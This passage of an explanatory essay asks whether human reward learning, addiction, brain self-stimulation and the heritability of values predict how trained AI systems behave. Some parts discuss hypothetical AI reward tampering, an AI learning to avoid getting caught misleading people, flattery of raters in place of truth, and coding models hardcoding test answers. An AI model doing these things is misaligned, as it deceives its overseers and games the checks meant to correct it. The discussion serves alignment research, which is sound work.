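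In a 2025 exchange with Byrnes, a reader said that people's reluctance to use cocaine suggests that learning within a lifetime does not fully explain their behavior. When any mistake is fatal, a species can still learn by trial and error because other individuals survive, but an individual cannot. The reader argued that evolution had shaped us to care about real things, and that an agent relying only on its own reinforcement learning would drift toward wireheading.

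Byrnes gave the example of an agent that earns reward when someone presses a button on a wall. The reader answered that a very simple agent might be satisfied with videos of the button. A smarter one would want the real button pressed, and a slightly smarter one might notice the wire behind the wall and want to use that instead. Training would have to stop at exactly the right level of understanding, which the reader thought unlikely.

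Byrnes replied that an agent with a history of button presses could understand the wiring without wanting to short it, because it might think that cutting into the wall would ruin the best thing in the world. Videos would not satisfy it for long, because no reward follows them. He compared this to a depressed woman who puts on the jazz she used to love, finds she no longer enjoys it, and turns it off. He agreed that the agent would keep wireheading once it had tried it.

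Byrnes agreed that evolution matters, and argued that it often works through rewards. For example, natural selection gave people an innate fear of heights, and each person then learns to avoid particular cliffs. The evolutionary and learning explanations overlap, but they imply different effects of exposure to an intense artificial reward. If evolution had fixed our attachment to real things independently of learning, a few doses should leave it mostly intact, but if the attachment is learned, they should be able to overturn it. People become addicted by taking cocaine, not by reading about it, which supports Byrnes on this point.

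### Are people good evidence about reinforcement learning?

Another objection, from a commenter on Turner's essay, is that the brain does much more than search for behavior that brings reward. The commenter doubted that reinforcement learning produces people's fear of death or their hopes for their children. If other processes produce such desires, the fact that people don't pursue reward is weak evidence about an AI trained mainly by reward.

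*Where does value come from?*, by Juechems and Summerfield, also describes open problems for reinforcement learning as a model of animal behavior, including why the value of the same thing changes so much with context. The dog owner's fixed value of 6 leaves this out, since a walk is worth less in a storm or after a long day.

Byrnes replied to the commenter that any realistic learning agent has many other parts, such as a world model that learns by prediction and software for moving information around. He would still call the whole thing a reinforcement learning agent. He also said he would have softened Turner's conclusion from saying that agents won't try to maximize reward to saying that they won't necessarily do so. The human evidence seems to support only the weaker claim.

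The commenter also objected that the reward can differ slightly from the task in almost every situation. For example, an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always earn a little more reward by working out what the rater will like instead of what is true. A drug is a single option that a person can avoid, but the AI can't avoid these situations, because they make up its training. Byrnes replied that other features of training could still favor the policy that completes the task, even if it earned slightly less reward. His reply shows that reward optimization isn't certain in such a case, but the analogy with refusing a first cigarette no longer applies.

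### Wireheading without a desire for reward

Leo Gao, an AI researcher, agrees with Turner that training on reward does not generally produce policies whose goal is reward, but he denies that this rules out wireheading. If a program's reward is a number in its computer's memory, one policy it could learn is to overwrite that number with a huge one. This policy scores higher than any policy that does the intended task, and a powerful enough learning algorithm will tend to find it.

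The successful policy does not need a concept of reward. Its goal may just be for a certain memory location to hold a large number, just as another policy's goal might be for trash to be in a can. Gao goes further and argues that when the reward machinery is part of the world, no policy could have a preference about "reward" as such, because any such preference is really a preference about some physical fact. Whether an agent wireheads then depends on how thoroughly the learning algorithm searches, how easy tampering is, and which policies the algorithm finds most easily.

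Gao applies this to people as well. A person's reward circuitry is fairly simple and doesn't respond to electrodes until the current flows, but the rest of the brain can foresee the danger and avoid it. On this view, most people avoid wireheading because their planning is better than their reward system's ability to find new sources of reward. When someone takes a drug without foreseeing its effects, the reward system changes that person's desires.

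Turner commented that he had come to agree with Gao's main points. They are consistent with the example of the dog owner, who was safe only as long as nothing led to a first dose, and they show what that safety depends on. An AI system may go through millions of training episodes before it can plan well, and developers could give it a learning algorithm that searches much harder than dopamine-based learning does. The system might then come to seek reward directly, even though most people do not.

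### How stable are adult values?

If people judge plans by their current values and avoid experiences that would overturn those values, adult values should change slowly. Psychologists have tested this by asking the same people about their values many years apart. Most of these studies ask how important people consider broad ideals such as security, achievement, kindness and pleasure.

Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, surveyed 1,599 people in the Netherlands about nine values, seven times from 2008 to 2020. The participants were between 16 and 84 years old at the start. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values at the start and the end. A correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking, and 0 would mean no relationship. They also checked whether the people who cared most about a given value in 2008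 were still the ones who cared most about it in 2020.

| Generation | Match between a person's own rankings | Match between people's positions on each value |
|---|---|---|
| Silent generation | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Baby boomers | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Generation X | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| Millennials | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Everyone | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The average of 0.44 in the last column is not much lower than the 0.53 for surveys only one to three years apart. Much of the gap between these numbers and 1 is probably noise, since people answer the same question slightly differently on different days. If the noise was about equal in every survey, dividing 0.44 by 0.53 gives a rough upper limit of 0.83 for the true correlation over 12 years, which would be high but still allows for some real change.

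Individuals also differed greatly. For a quarter of the participants, the two rankings correlated at less than 0.47, and at least one person's ranking had almost completely reversed. Most of the change over time occurred among Millennials, the youngest group. Leijen and colleagues found no overall trend in the oldest generation.

Other studies also find that values change slowly. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys, one of 1,209 highly educated peace activists and one representative of the population, and found that people's values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than before. According to *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, these surveys covered 18 and 26 years, much longer than most earlier research. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values*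 (2025) also found gradual change, and values seemed to influence attitudes on subjects such as marriage more than the attitudes influenced values.

For *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. The most relevant result for Turner's argument is that the values people considered most important tended to be the most stable. Personality traits, such as being anxious or organized, were no more stable when they were strong than when they were weak.

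We would expect this if people protect the values they care about most. But Lake and colleagues suggest it could also happen because people act more often on their important values, and acting on a value strengthens it. Ordinary reinforcement could strengthen values this way without any foresight. The sample may also exaggerate stability, because about 60% of the original participants had left by the final survey, and those who left had cared more about pleasure and excitement than those who stayed.

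Surveys like these measure what people say they care about under ordinary conditions. Few participants would have encountered anything like the drug in the example, so their stable answers don't show how much their values would change if they took it.

### Continuous learning or getting stuck?

Byrnes's 2023 essay contrasts two possible reasons why adults' values change slowly. People may learn patterns of thought and behavior as children and keep them for life. Or they may go on learning, but have little reason to change once they have gradually settled into whatever their innate rewards favor in their present surroundings.

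Byrnes thinks continuous learning is the main factor. Parents affect how children behave at home, but he reads studies of heredity as showing that most of these effects fade in adulthood. People often act differently with their families than with their friends. Whole societies also change their views, as Americans did on same-sex marriage. Byrnes overstates this example when he writes that almost nobody opposes it now. Some of the shift came from younger people replacing older ones, but many adults did change their views.

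Byrnes accepts that some learned patterns persist, such as childhood accents, which usually last, and phobias, which can. A person who panics at the thought of spiders may keep panicking through thousands of harmless encounters because the fear itself makes each one unpleasant. He expects most other patterns to be less fixed because life keeps "shaking the jar", as he calls it. People move, change jobs, fall in love and meet new friends, so they try many ways of living and discover which ones suit them.

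This is in tension with the explanation of why people avoid drugs. The more widely people explore, the closer their values should come to what their innate rewards favor. People can keep a few dangerous options out of that process by deliberately avoiding them, if they recognize the danger in advance. Byrnes's account implies that reward has considerable influence on hobbies, careers and friendships in the long run. A commenter on his essay doubted that this influence would have time to take full effect. There are so many possible ways to live that someone who starts among one group of them may need more than a lifetime to reach another.

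### Too much updating or too little

Developers of an AI that learned as people do would have to decide how long its desires should keep changing. Byrnes's 2025 essay calls this a dilemma and separates learning about the world from learning what to want. Someone who hears that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gains a belief but no new desire, whereas someone who enjoys a new activity wants to do it again. A useful AI has to keep learning about the world, but its developers could slow or stop changes to its desires.

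If they let the updates continue, the AI's desires will match the reward function more and more closely, including its mistakes. If the reward depends on human approval, the AI might come to like plans that force people to approve, such as Byrnes's example of kidnapping their families. He compares the pressure toward such exploits to a river's tendency to flow into the sea. In the dog owner's case, continued updating would take the drug's value all the way to 20.

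Setting the learning rate to 0 would keep the drug's value at −4, but it would also preserve every other early judgment, including mistaken ones. A child who hated olives would never learn to like them. Developers also can't simply stop the updates after a good start, because the AI may learn the wrong lesson first. Byrnes expects an AI to learn "don't get caught misleading people" before "don't mislead people", since people get annoyed only when they notice.

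Byrnes thinks human compassion may work through selective updating. Suppose a supernatural being offers you a button that will destroy a planet of peaceful aliens and give your spouse a bubble tea, and nobody will ever know you pressed it. Most people would refuse, even though they have never met an alien. Byrnes hypothesizes that the brain learns to recognize when it is thinking about another person, and that it updates this ability only when real people are present. The ability would still work when they are absent, so thinking about distant suffering would remain unpleasant, and harming people in secret would not train the reaction away.

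A reader objected that compassion has often failed even toward people nearby. For most of history, people who lived alongside slaves and saw them suffer had no moral objection to slavery. The reader thought much of morality comes from culture and reasoning, which people absorb until their feelings change. The updating of desires would then have a more positive role than in Byrnes's account, since new moral feelings have to be able to replace old ones.

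Stopping the updates would also cause problems that are hard to predict. One is that an AI's final goals would depend on what it happened to learn early. Byrnes considers this minor compared with the problem of what he calls concept extrapolation, applying an old idea to situations that nobody had in mind when the AI learned it. For example, suppose developers have fixed "human flourishing" as an AI's goal, and new technology then makes possible a way of life that fits some of the phrase's associations and conflicts with others.

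A person in that position would think about the new way of life from several angles and notice how each one felt. Byrnes argues that the phrase seems clear to us partly because it is nearly a synonym for "good", so we consult our moral reactions whenever we apply it. An AI without those reactions would have only the associations, and it might form a preference almost at random or become indifferent.

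The reader who raised slavery was less worried about this, and pointed out that language models such as Claude already reason in detail about unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions from human text and later training. Byrnes had anticipated a similar objection. He answered that even strange cases may be familiar to a language model, because science fiction and people's reactions to it are all over the internet, but that the future will contain some cases as new to it as the modern world would be to an ancient Egyptian.

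## When do people exploit their own reward systems?

Few of the people in those surveys had a reliable way to stimulate their own reward circuits. Some laboratory animals and a few patients have had one, and many more people have taken drugs that act on the same circuits. Critics of the lifetime analogy cite these cases as evidence that learners exploit their reward systems once they can.

### Rats with electrodes

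The psychologist James Olds discovered the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he was using a hand-held button to send brief pulses of current into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to where it had received the last pulse. Olds and Milner published the finding in 1954 in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*.

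Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, describes the standard experiment. When a rat stepped on a pedal, current flowed through a wire in its brain for at most half a second, and the rat had to release the pedal and press again to get more. The rat never got any other reward for pressing. Even with no current, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was next to the only opening they could look out of. After that they pressed about 5 times an hour or less. With the current on, the rate depended on where the wire ended:

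| Position of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Anterior hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Posterior hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed a pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes in the forebrain, however, seemed to get enough. One of them pressed 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, and still only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal for 24 hours.

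Olds also measured how much pain rats would endure for the stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one end of a box, and then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more at the other end. Well-fed rats endured more painful foot shocks for stimulation than rats that had not eaten for 24 hours endured for food. In 1965, Routtenberg and Lindy gave rats one hour a day to press one lever for food or another for stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus starved.

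Olds's current activated every cell near the tip of the wire. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* describes a more precise experiment, in which mice could press a lever to trigger a laser that activated only their dopamine neurons. All of the mice came to prefer that lever, and they showed no sign of satiation.

The animals were wireheading, since they triggered the reward signal without obtaining food, water or a mate. But the experiments made this very easy. The pedal was placed where a rat was almost guaranteed to find it, the box contained little else of interest, and a rat can't foresee what the pedal will do to its desires. The experiments are good evidence of what happens to a learner after discovering such a pedal, but much weaker evidence about whether a learner that can plan would go looking for one.

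### People with electrodes

The psychiatrist Robert Heath began implanting electrodes in the brains of psychiatric patients in the 1950s. His best-known patient, whom he called B-19, was a suicidally depressed 24-year-old man with epilepsy. Heath stimulated his brain to try to make him heterosexual, which doctors now recognize as unethical. He also gave B-19 a button to stimulate his own septal region, an area deep in the forebrain. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* quotes Heath's account that B-19 pressed the button 1,200 times in one three-hour period, and 1,500 and 900 times on two other occasions. B-19 protested each time Heath took the device away.

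The best-documented case of compulsion is that of a 48-year-old woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode in her thalamus to treat chronic pain. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the 1986 medical report. The stimulation also gave her erotic sensations, though never an orgasm. At worst, she used the stimulator all day, neglecting her family and hygiene, and she developed an ulcer on the finger that turned the dial. She continued despite episodes of abnormal heart rhythm and often tampered with the device to increase the stimulation. At times she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back.

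These cases show that a person can behave much like Olds's rats, but we can't estimate from them how often people would. Doctors publish cases because they are unusual, these patients were seriously ill, and several accounts from Heath's time describe the same few people. Surgeons have since implanted electrodes in well over 100,000 patients, mostly for movement disorders, and reports of compulsive use remain rare. This is only weak evidence of human restraint, because most of these electrodes are not aimed at reward circuits and patients usually have limited control over the settings.

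It is also unclear how much the patients enjoyed the stimulation. Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that it gave B-19 pleasure and euphoria, but this was their description, and they did not quote him saying that it felt good. The stimulation made him want more sex rather than replacing it. *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, by the physiologist José Delgado, describes a man with narcolepsy who could stimulate several places in his brain over 17 weeks. He chose a septal site most often and said it made him feel "good", as if he were approaching an orgasm. But he could never reach one, and often felt impatient and anxious.

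In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), Heath concluded from two patients that people will stimulate their own brains at high rates for reasons other than pleasure. One patient kept pressing the button because he felt he was about to recover a memory, but he never quite did.

In 2008, Schlaepfer and colleagues reported on depressed patients with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a major target of dopamine neurons. The patients usually could not tell whether the current was on. But when it came on, one man said he would like to visit Cologne Cathedral, and went the next day, and a woman said she wanted to take up bowling again after 12 years.

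### Wanting without liking

A theory by the psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge explains such cases by distinguishing liking, the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the pull that a reward and its cues exert on attention and behavior. They put "wanting" in quotation marks because it can operate without conscious desire. They hold that dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking.

Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human babies do, and researchers treat the lip-licking as a sign of enjoyment. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98% to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas. These rats never ate or drank voluntarily, but they still licked their lips as usual when experimenters put sugar water in their mouths. Conversely, stimulating dopamine systems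 makes rats pursue food harder without making them show more enjoyment of it. Injecting opioids into a spot of about one cubic millimeter in the nucleus accumbens does increase the signs of enjoyment.

The results in people are similar. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, the drug L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine, does not make ordinary people report more pleasure. When amphetamine causes a surge of dopamine, the size of the surge correlates much more strongly with how much people want more of the drug than with how much they like it. In another experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very weak dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless and that they had pressed them equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more.

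Robinson and Berridge use the distinction between wanting and liking to explain addiction. Repeated drug use can sensitize a vulnerable person's dopamine system for years, so that the sight of a pipe or a needle triggers an intense urge, without necessarily changing how much the person likes the drug. One study followed drinkers for 10 years, and those who developed an alcohol disorder came to want alcohol more but liked it about as much as before. In an extreme demonstration, experimenters stimulated part of the amygdala whenever a rat touched a rod that gave it painful shocks, and the rats climbed over a barrier to touch the rod again.

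According to *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, people mostly want what they like in ordinary life, and wanting and liking tend to separate when drugs or disease interfere with dopamine. This limits what the theory implies about everyday desires, but critics of the lifetime analogy rely on cases involving drugs and electrodes.

Parkinson's disease provides the best human evidence, because doctors deliberately change patients' dopamine levels. Patients who take no medication are less likely than other people to abuse drugs. But Robinson and Berridge report that among those taking drugs that stimulate dopamine receptors directly, up to 45% may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or eat. The urges often disappear when the medication is reduced. *Medications, Deep Brain Stimulation, and Other Factors Influencing Impulse Control Disorders*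 cites a large study of patients who had brain surgery for the disease, after which doctors can often lower the dose. Impulse control disorders went away in 69% of the patients who had them before surgery, although other patients first developed them afterward.

Most of these patients wanted to win at slot machines or buy clothes, not to get more dopamine. A smaller group craves the medication itself and takes far more than prescribed. In *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, De la Casa-Fages and Grandas (2011) call this condition potentially very disabling. Even these patients don't necessarily like the medication more than other patients do. This fits Turner's view that reward shapes what a learner pursues without becoming the learner's aim. It is not very reassuring, though, because the resulting pursuits can still ruin a person's life.

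### How many drug users become dependent?

Taking cocaine or heroin is wireheading in a looser sense, because the drug acts on the reward system chemically rather than through an electrode. Enough people have used drugs, but not electrodes, for researchers to calculate rates.

Two large American surveys are the usual sources. James Anthony and colleagues (1994) counted how many users had become dependent by the time of the interview, while Catalina Lopez-Quintero and colleagues (2011) projected how many would become dependent in their lifetimes.

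| Drug | Dependent by the time of the survey | Projected over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | 32% | 68% |
| Heroin | 23% | not estimated |
| Cocaine | 17% | 21% |
| Alcohol | 15% | 23% |

Robinson and Berridge give a higher range for heroin, 25% to 40% of those who try it. Both surveys took place before illegally made fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, spread through the American drug supply.

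Most people who use a drug do not become dependent on it, but tobacco is a serious exception. A 2018 review by Birge and colleagues also found that about two-thirds of people who try a cigarette go on to smoke daily, at least for a time. Nicotine gives much less intense pleasure than heroin, but cigarettes are legal, quick to smoke and compatible with a job, and a smoker may take hundreds of puffs a day. This supports the critics' claim that ease of access matters more than the strength of a single dose.

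People who try illegal drugs are not a random sample, since they may be unusually impulsive or unhappy. Patients who take prescribed opioids are closer to a random sample, and Robinson and Berridge report that under 4% of them develop problematic use. The hypothetical dog owner, who preferred the drug after a single forced dose, is therefore a poor model of most patients. The simple learning rule leaves out the setting, the purpose of the dose and what else the person has to live for. Still, patients usually take limited doses under supervision, so their low rate doesn't show what would happen if they had unlimited access.

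The rule may also leave out something that makes drugs more dangerous. In the dog owner's case, the drug's value can rise no further than 20. The neuroscientist David Redish proposed in 2004 that cocaine avoids this limit by raising dopamine chemically, however well the user predicts the dose. In simplified form:

δ = max(r − V + D, D)

Here δ is the error signal, r the reward, V the expected reward and D the drug's direct effect on the signal. If D is 2 and the learning rate is 0.5, every dose adds at least 1 to the drug's value, so the value rises without limit. The theory predicts that cocaine prevents blocking, because even a fully expected dose would leave an error to learn from. Panlilio and colleagues tested this in rats in 2007 and found that blocking still occurred, so cocaine's value probably does have a limit, at least under the conditions they tested.

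### Drugs against other rewards

American soldiers in Vietnam had easy access to cheap, very pure heroin. The sociologist Lee Robins interviewed men who returned in September 1971, and almost half said they had tried heroin or opium there. About a fifth of all the men had been addicted, which is more than 40% of those who had tried either drug.

To the government's surprise, only about 5% of the men who had been addicted in Vietnam were addicted again within their first year at home, and 12% within three years. Scarcity doesn't fully explain this, because nearly half of them used heroin again after they returned. They knew how it felt and could still find it, but most did not go back to regular use.

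A change of setting probably helped the veterans. Robinson and Berridge note that a sensitized brain reacts to drug cues mainly in places where the person has taken the drug. Flight attendants who smoke, for example, typically feel little craving until the end of a long flight. The veterans had left behind almost everything they associated with heroin. Regaining their families, jobs and ordinary pleasures may also have helped. This second explanation matters more for the lifetime analogy because, if it is right, wireheading need not be permanent in a learner that has other rewards.

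In experiments, rats often choose other rewards over addictive drugs. In 2007, Magalie Lenoir and colleagues let rats choose between an infusion of cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and 94% preferred the sweet water. Larger doses of cocaine did not reverse the preference, and it held even in rats that had been steadily increasing their cocaine intake. In 2018, Marco Venniro and colleagues let rats choose between methamphetamine or heroin and a minute or so with another rat. The rats overwhelmingly chose the other rat, but they went back to the drug when the researchers delayed the social contact or punished them for choosing it.

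So the alternative has to be immediate and safe, which it often isn't for a lonely or unemployed person. Even an available alternative doesn't always help, since the rats that starved had a food lever beside them. When experimenters paired amygdala stimulation with cocaine, rats pursued only cocaine and ignored sugar, and pairing it with sugar had the opposite effect. Other rewards can compete with a drug, but they seem to lose to a strong enough direct intervention in the brain.

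### Food, gambling and targets

Critics also point to overeating. In 2019, Kevin Hall and colleagues had 20 adults live in a hospital research unit for four weeks. They got ultra-processed meals, made largely from industrial ingredients, for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two. Both diets offered the same amounts of calories, sugar, fat and fiber, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 more calories a day on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, and they lost the same amount on the other diet. They rated the two diets as equally pleasant.

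A longer trial in England, published by Samuel Dicken and colleagues in 2025, found a smaller difference. Its 55 participants ate each diet at home for eight weeks, and both diets followed the official nutritional guidelines. They lost about 2% of their body weight on the minimally processed diet and about 1% on the ultra-processed diet.

Manufacturers can design food that people eat too much of, but this is not wireheading as defined here because, as with ice cream, the person gets the sugar and fat that the innate reward responds to. Such food also doesn't seem to affect the brain as addictive drugs do. Valerie Darcey and colleagues (2025) scanned 50 adults after they drank a milkshake high in fat and sugar and found no significant rise in dopamine on average. A love of milkshakes is better described as a taste that natural selection would not have favored in people surrounded by cheap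 calories. Saccharin is closer to specification gaming because it triggers the sugar detector without supplying energy, though this description only works if we treat evolution as a designer.

Gambling is harder to classify. Someone who bets to win money is pursuing an ordinary reward, but some regular slot-machine players told the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll that they played to stay in a trance they called "the zone", and that winning could interrupt it. Their behavior is much closer to wireheading. Uncertainty may contribute to this behavior, since Robinson and Berridge report that rats are more attracted to a cue that predicts food half the time than to one that always does.

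In 2024, Tran and colleagues estimated that 46% of adults worldwide had gambled in the past year and that 1.4% had a serious gambling problem, or about 3% of those who gambled. Among adults who used online casinos or slot machines, they estimated that about 16% had a serious problem. People already prone to addiction may choose these games, so the games may not cause the whole difference. But critics who believe faster and easier access leads to more compulsive use would expect such a difference.

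Cheating to meet targets is usually specification gaming. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago school tests for suspicious strings of identical answers and for gains that vanished the following year. In 2003, they estimated that teachers or administrators had cheated in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year. Cheating became more common when the stakes rose. At Wells Fargo, an American bank with aggressive sales goals, employees opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers may not have authorized.

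These teachers and bankers wanted to keep their jobs or earn a bonus. They were not stimulating their own reward circuits, and few would have cared about a test score or an account total for its own sake. A coding model that hardcodes the answers to its tests resembles them much more than B-19. People with ordinary values will sometimes game a badly designed target under enough pressure.

### Would a more capable agent have easier access?

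Critics think this evidence supports the view that people refrain from wireheading mainly because they lack a safe and reliable way to do it. An AI system that could overwrite its own reward might not face the consequences that deter drug users. It could remain competent and use its abilities to protect its access. On this view, the relevant human cases are the soldiers in Vietnam and the woman with the dial, and the low rates among hospital patients result from circumstances that would not apply to an AI.

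Proponents of the lifetime analogy reply that most people do not become addicted even when drugs are easy to get. More than half the soldiers who tried opioids in Vietnam avoided addiction, and most of the others recovered. Many people who are dependent also wish they did not want the drug. In a 2022 American government survey, 68% of adult smokers said they wanted to quit. This is hard to explain if people want whatever brings the most reward, but makes sense if they have many learned values and the drug has strengthened only one of their desires.

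But only about 9% of the smokers had succeeded in quitting in the past year. Robinson and Berridge call addiction a motivational compulsion, a temptation that a person can resist many times but probably not every time. Someone who has five urges a day and resists 99% of them has about a 22% chance of getting through a month without giving in (0.99¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.22). Similarly, an AI's other values offer little assurance that it won't exploit its reward system.

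Those values could matter more if the agent could act on them. People increasingly use medicine to weaken desires they would rather not have. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 12% of American adults said they had taken injectable drugs such as semaglutide to lose weight, about twice the share in early 2024. These drugs work largely by reducing appetite. An AI with access to its own reward system might likewise be able to remove a craving it disliked, as long as it acted while its other values were still strong enough to make it want to.

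## How much do human values depend on innate circuitry?

Most people grow up to care about others, at least to some degree. Critics of the lifetime analogy argue that people learn to care only because evolution gave humans an unusual set of rewards to learn from. An AI system learns from whatever reward its developers write, so it could learn exactly as a person does and still acquire values that no person has. The strength of this objection depends on how much genes shape what people care about, and how they do so.

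### What twin studies measure

In *The heritability of human values*, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory conflicts with behavior genetics, which compares relatives to estimate how much of the variation between people is genetic. He called shard theory a relatively "Blank Slate" theory because it accepts a few innate rewards, such as pleasure in sugar, and attributes nearly everything else to experience. He noted that even the most radical behaviorists of the 1920s accepted a few innate rewards.

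The field's main statistic is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait within one population that genetic differences account for:

h² = variance due to genetic differences / total variance

Researchers usually estimate it from twins. Identical twins have almost the same genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins grow up in equally similar conditions, any extra resemblance between identical twins must come from their genes. The simplest estimate doubles the difference between the two correlations:

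h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

If scores on a questionnaire about tradition correlate at 0.50 in identical twins and 0.30 in fraternal twins, heritability is 0.40. The twins' shared home accounts for another 0.10, and the remaining 0.50 comes from experiences they do not share and from measurement error.

In 2015, Tinca Polderman and colleagues combined fifty years of twin studies covering 17,804 traits and found an average heritability of 49%. The shared home accounted for an average of 17% of the variation, though Miller describes its effect as negligible. For personality, Tena Vukasović and Denis Bratko (2015) combined 134 studies and estimated heritability at 40%. Their estimate was 47% from twin studies but 22% from studies of adoptees and other relatives, so twin studies may overestimate heritability. Peter Hatemi and colleagues (2014) put the heritability of political ideology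 at about 40%, using more than 12,000 pairs of twins from five democracies. Lauren Keller and colleagues (1992) found the same figure for what people value in a job, using a small group of twins raised apart.

Heritability measures how much of the variation among people is associated with genetic differences, so a figure of 40% for political views does not mean that genes supply 40% of a person's views. The heritability of finger number is low because nearly everyone's genes specify ten fingers, and most people with fewer have lost some in accidents. Similarly, an innate sympathy circuit that was identical in everyone would add nothing to heritability, even if nobody could be kind without it.

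Genes can also affect a value indirectly. A commenter on *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* pointed out that someone born small and weak has more reason to fear aggressive people, and might learn to be anxious without inheriting anything specific to anxiety. Twin studies also miss most effects of culture, because both twins almost always grow up in the same society. These studies establish that genetic differences influence values, but not how much of ordinary human decency depends on innate circuitry.

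### Can learned values be heritable?

Pope was surprised that Miller read shard theory as a blank-slate view. He replied that he had expected genes to explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, including values. In his view, the theory describes how genes can influence values and makes no strong prediction about how much they do, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. He also expected innate reward circuits to vary between individuals, and took the breeding of tame foxes as a sign of this, since breeders can only select for differences that already exist.

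Miller also disputed Turner's argument that the genome cannot locate a learned idea in the brain. He wrote that genes never need to locate anything in the finished body. They build slightly different versions of a trait, and the versions that work become more common. He thought Turner's reasoning would also imply that genes could not build a spine or a retina. But a retina forms in the same place in everyone, before the child has learned anything about the world. An innate fear of death would have to connect to an idea that each person learns separately, and Miller's comparison does not explain how genes could make that connection.

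His more interesting argument is that genes influence many traits more as people grow up, whereas their influence should fade if they set up a reward system before birth and experience did the rest. The heritability of intelligence rises from about 20% in infancy to about 80% in adulthood. In 2005, Laura Koenig and colleagues asked adult male twins how religious they were and how religious they had been while growing up. Genes accounted for 12% of the differences in remembered religiousness and 44% in current religiousness. The share due to the family home fell from 56% to 18%.

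Byrnes finds this unsurprising. In a comment on *The heritability of human values*, he imagines a woman named Alice whose innate rewards would make authoritarian politics appealing to her. As a sheltered child, she never hears an argument for it. By adulthood she has read more and met more people, so she has probably come across such arguments and found them appealing. Byrnes says he does not know what kind of innate reward could have this effect.

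The learning rule used for the monkey and the dog owner shows how learning itself can raise heritability. Suppose people's initial liking for an activity depends only on their upbringing, the reward it brings them depends only on their genes, and both vary equally across the population. With a learning rate of 0.2, the genetic share of the differences in liking grows quickly:

| Times a person has tried the activity | Differences in liking due to genes |
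|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 6% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 5 | 81% |
| 10 | 99% |

Real figures stay well below 99%, partly because people keep having different experiences and questionnaires are imprecise. Pope made the same point about artificial agents. An untrained agent acts randomly whatever its reward function is, and the reward function influences its behavior more as training proceeds.

Miller also cited brain scans, which show genetic influence on wiring throughout the cortex as well as in the deeper regions that compute reward. Byrnes and Pope accept this, since a cortex that learns from scratch can still have innate large-scale wiring. An image-recognition network likewise has a designed layout before it learns anything. Byrnes thinks the cortex's innate wiring biases each area toward learning certain kinds of patterns.

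In *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*, Byrnes goes further and argues that lifetime learning naturally leads to heritable personalities. People inherit different reward functions, and over the years each person settles into ways of living that suit their own. He thinks the two ideas seem incompatible mainly because people associate learning from reward with B. F. Skinner's behaviorism, and heredity with the evolutionary psychologists who opposed it.

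Some of the remaining disagreement is about the word "learning". Miller cited Cosmides and Tooby's idea that the genome leaves out information that a child's surroundings will reliably supply, such as the fact that dropped objects fall. He compared this to lungs, which need air to grow properly but do not "learn" their structure from it. Pope would call much of this process learning. Both descriptions are compatible with the twin studies.

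Byrnes's answer to Miller defends the idea of lifetime learning, but it also strengthens the objection about AI. If inherited differences in reward can lead two children from the same home to different adult values, a learner with entirely different rewards might develop values unlike either child's.

### A learning part and a steering part

*Two subsystems* (last revised in 2026) explains the innate rewards by dividing the brain into two parts. The larger part, which Byrnes believes learns from scratch, is the Learning Subsystem. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. It contains species-specific rules that evolved through natural selection and are encoded in the genome. Some rules control the body directly, for example by raising goosebumps in the cold. Others send training signals to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes thinks that squirrels and humans have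 roughly similar learning algorithms, and that a squirrel learns to bury nuts largely because its brainstem rewards different things than a human's does.

The two parts need separate sensory processing. A mouse has to run the first time it sees a dark shape expanding overhead, because the shape may be a hawk. Its visual cortex would first have to learn to recognize such shapes, so the brainstem has its own simple visual system, the superior colliculus, which can trigger running without the cortex.

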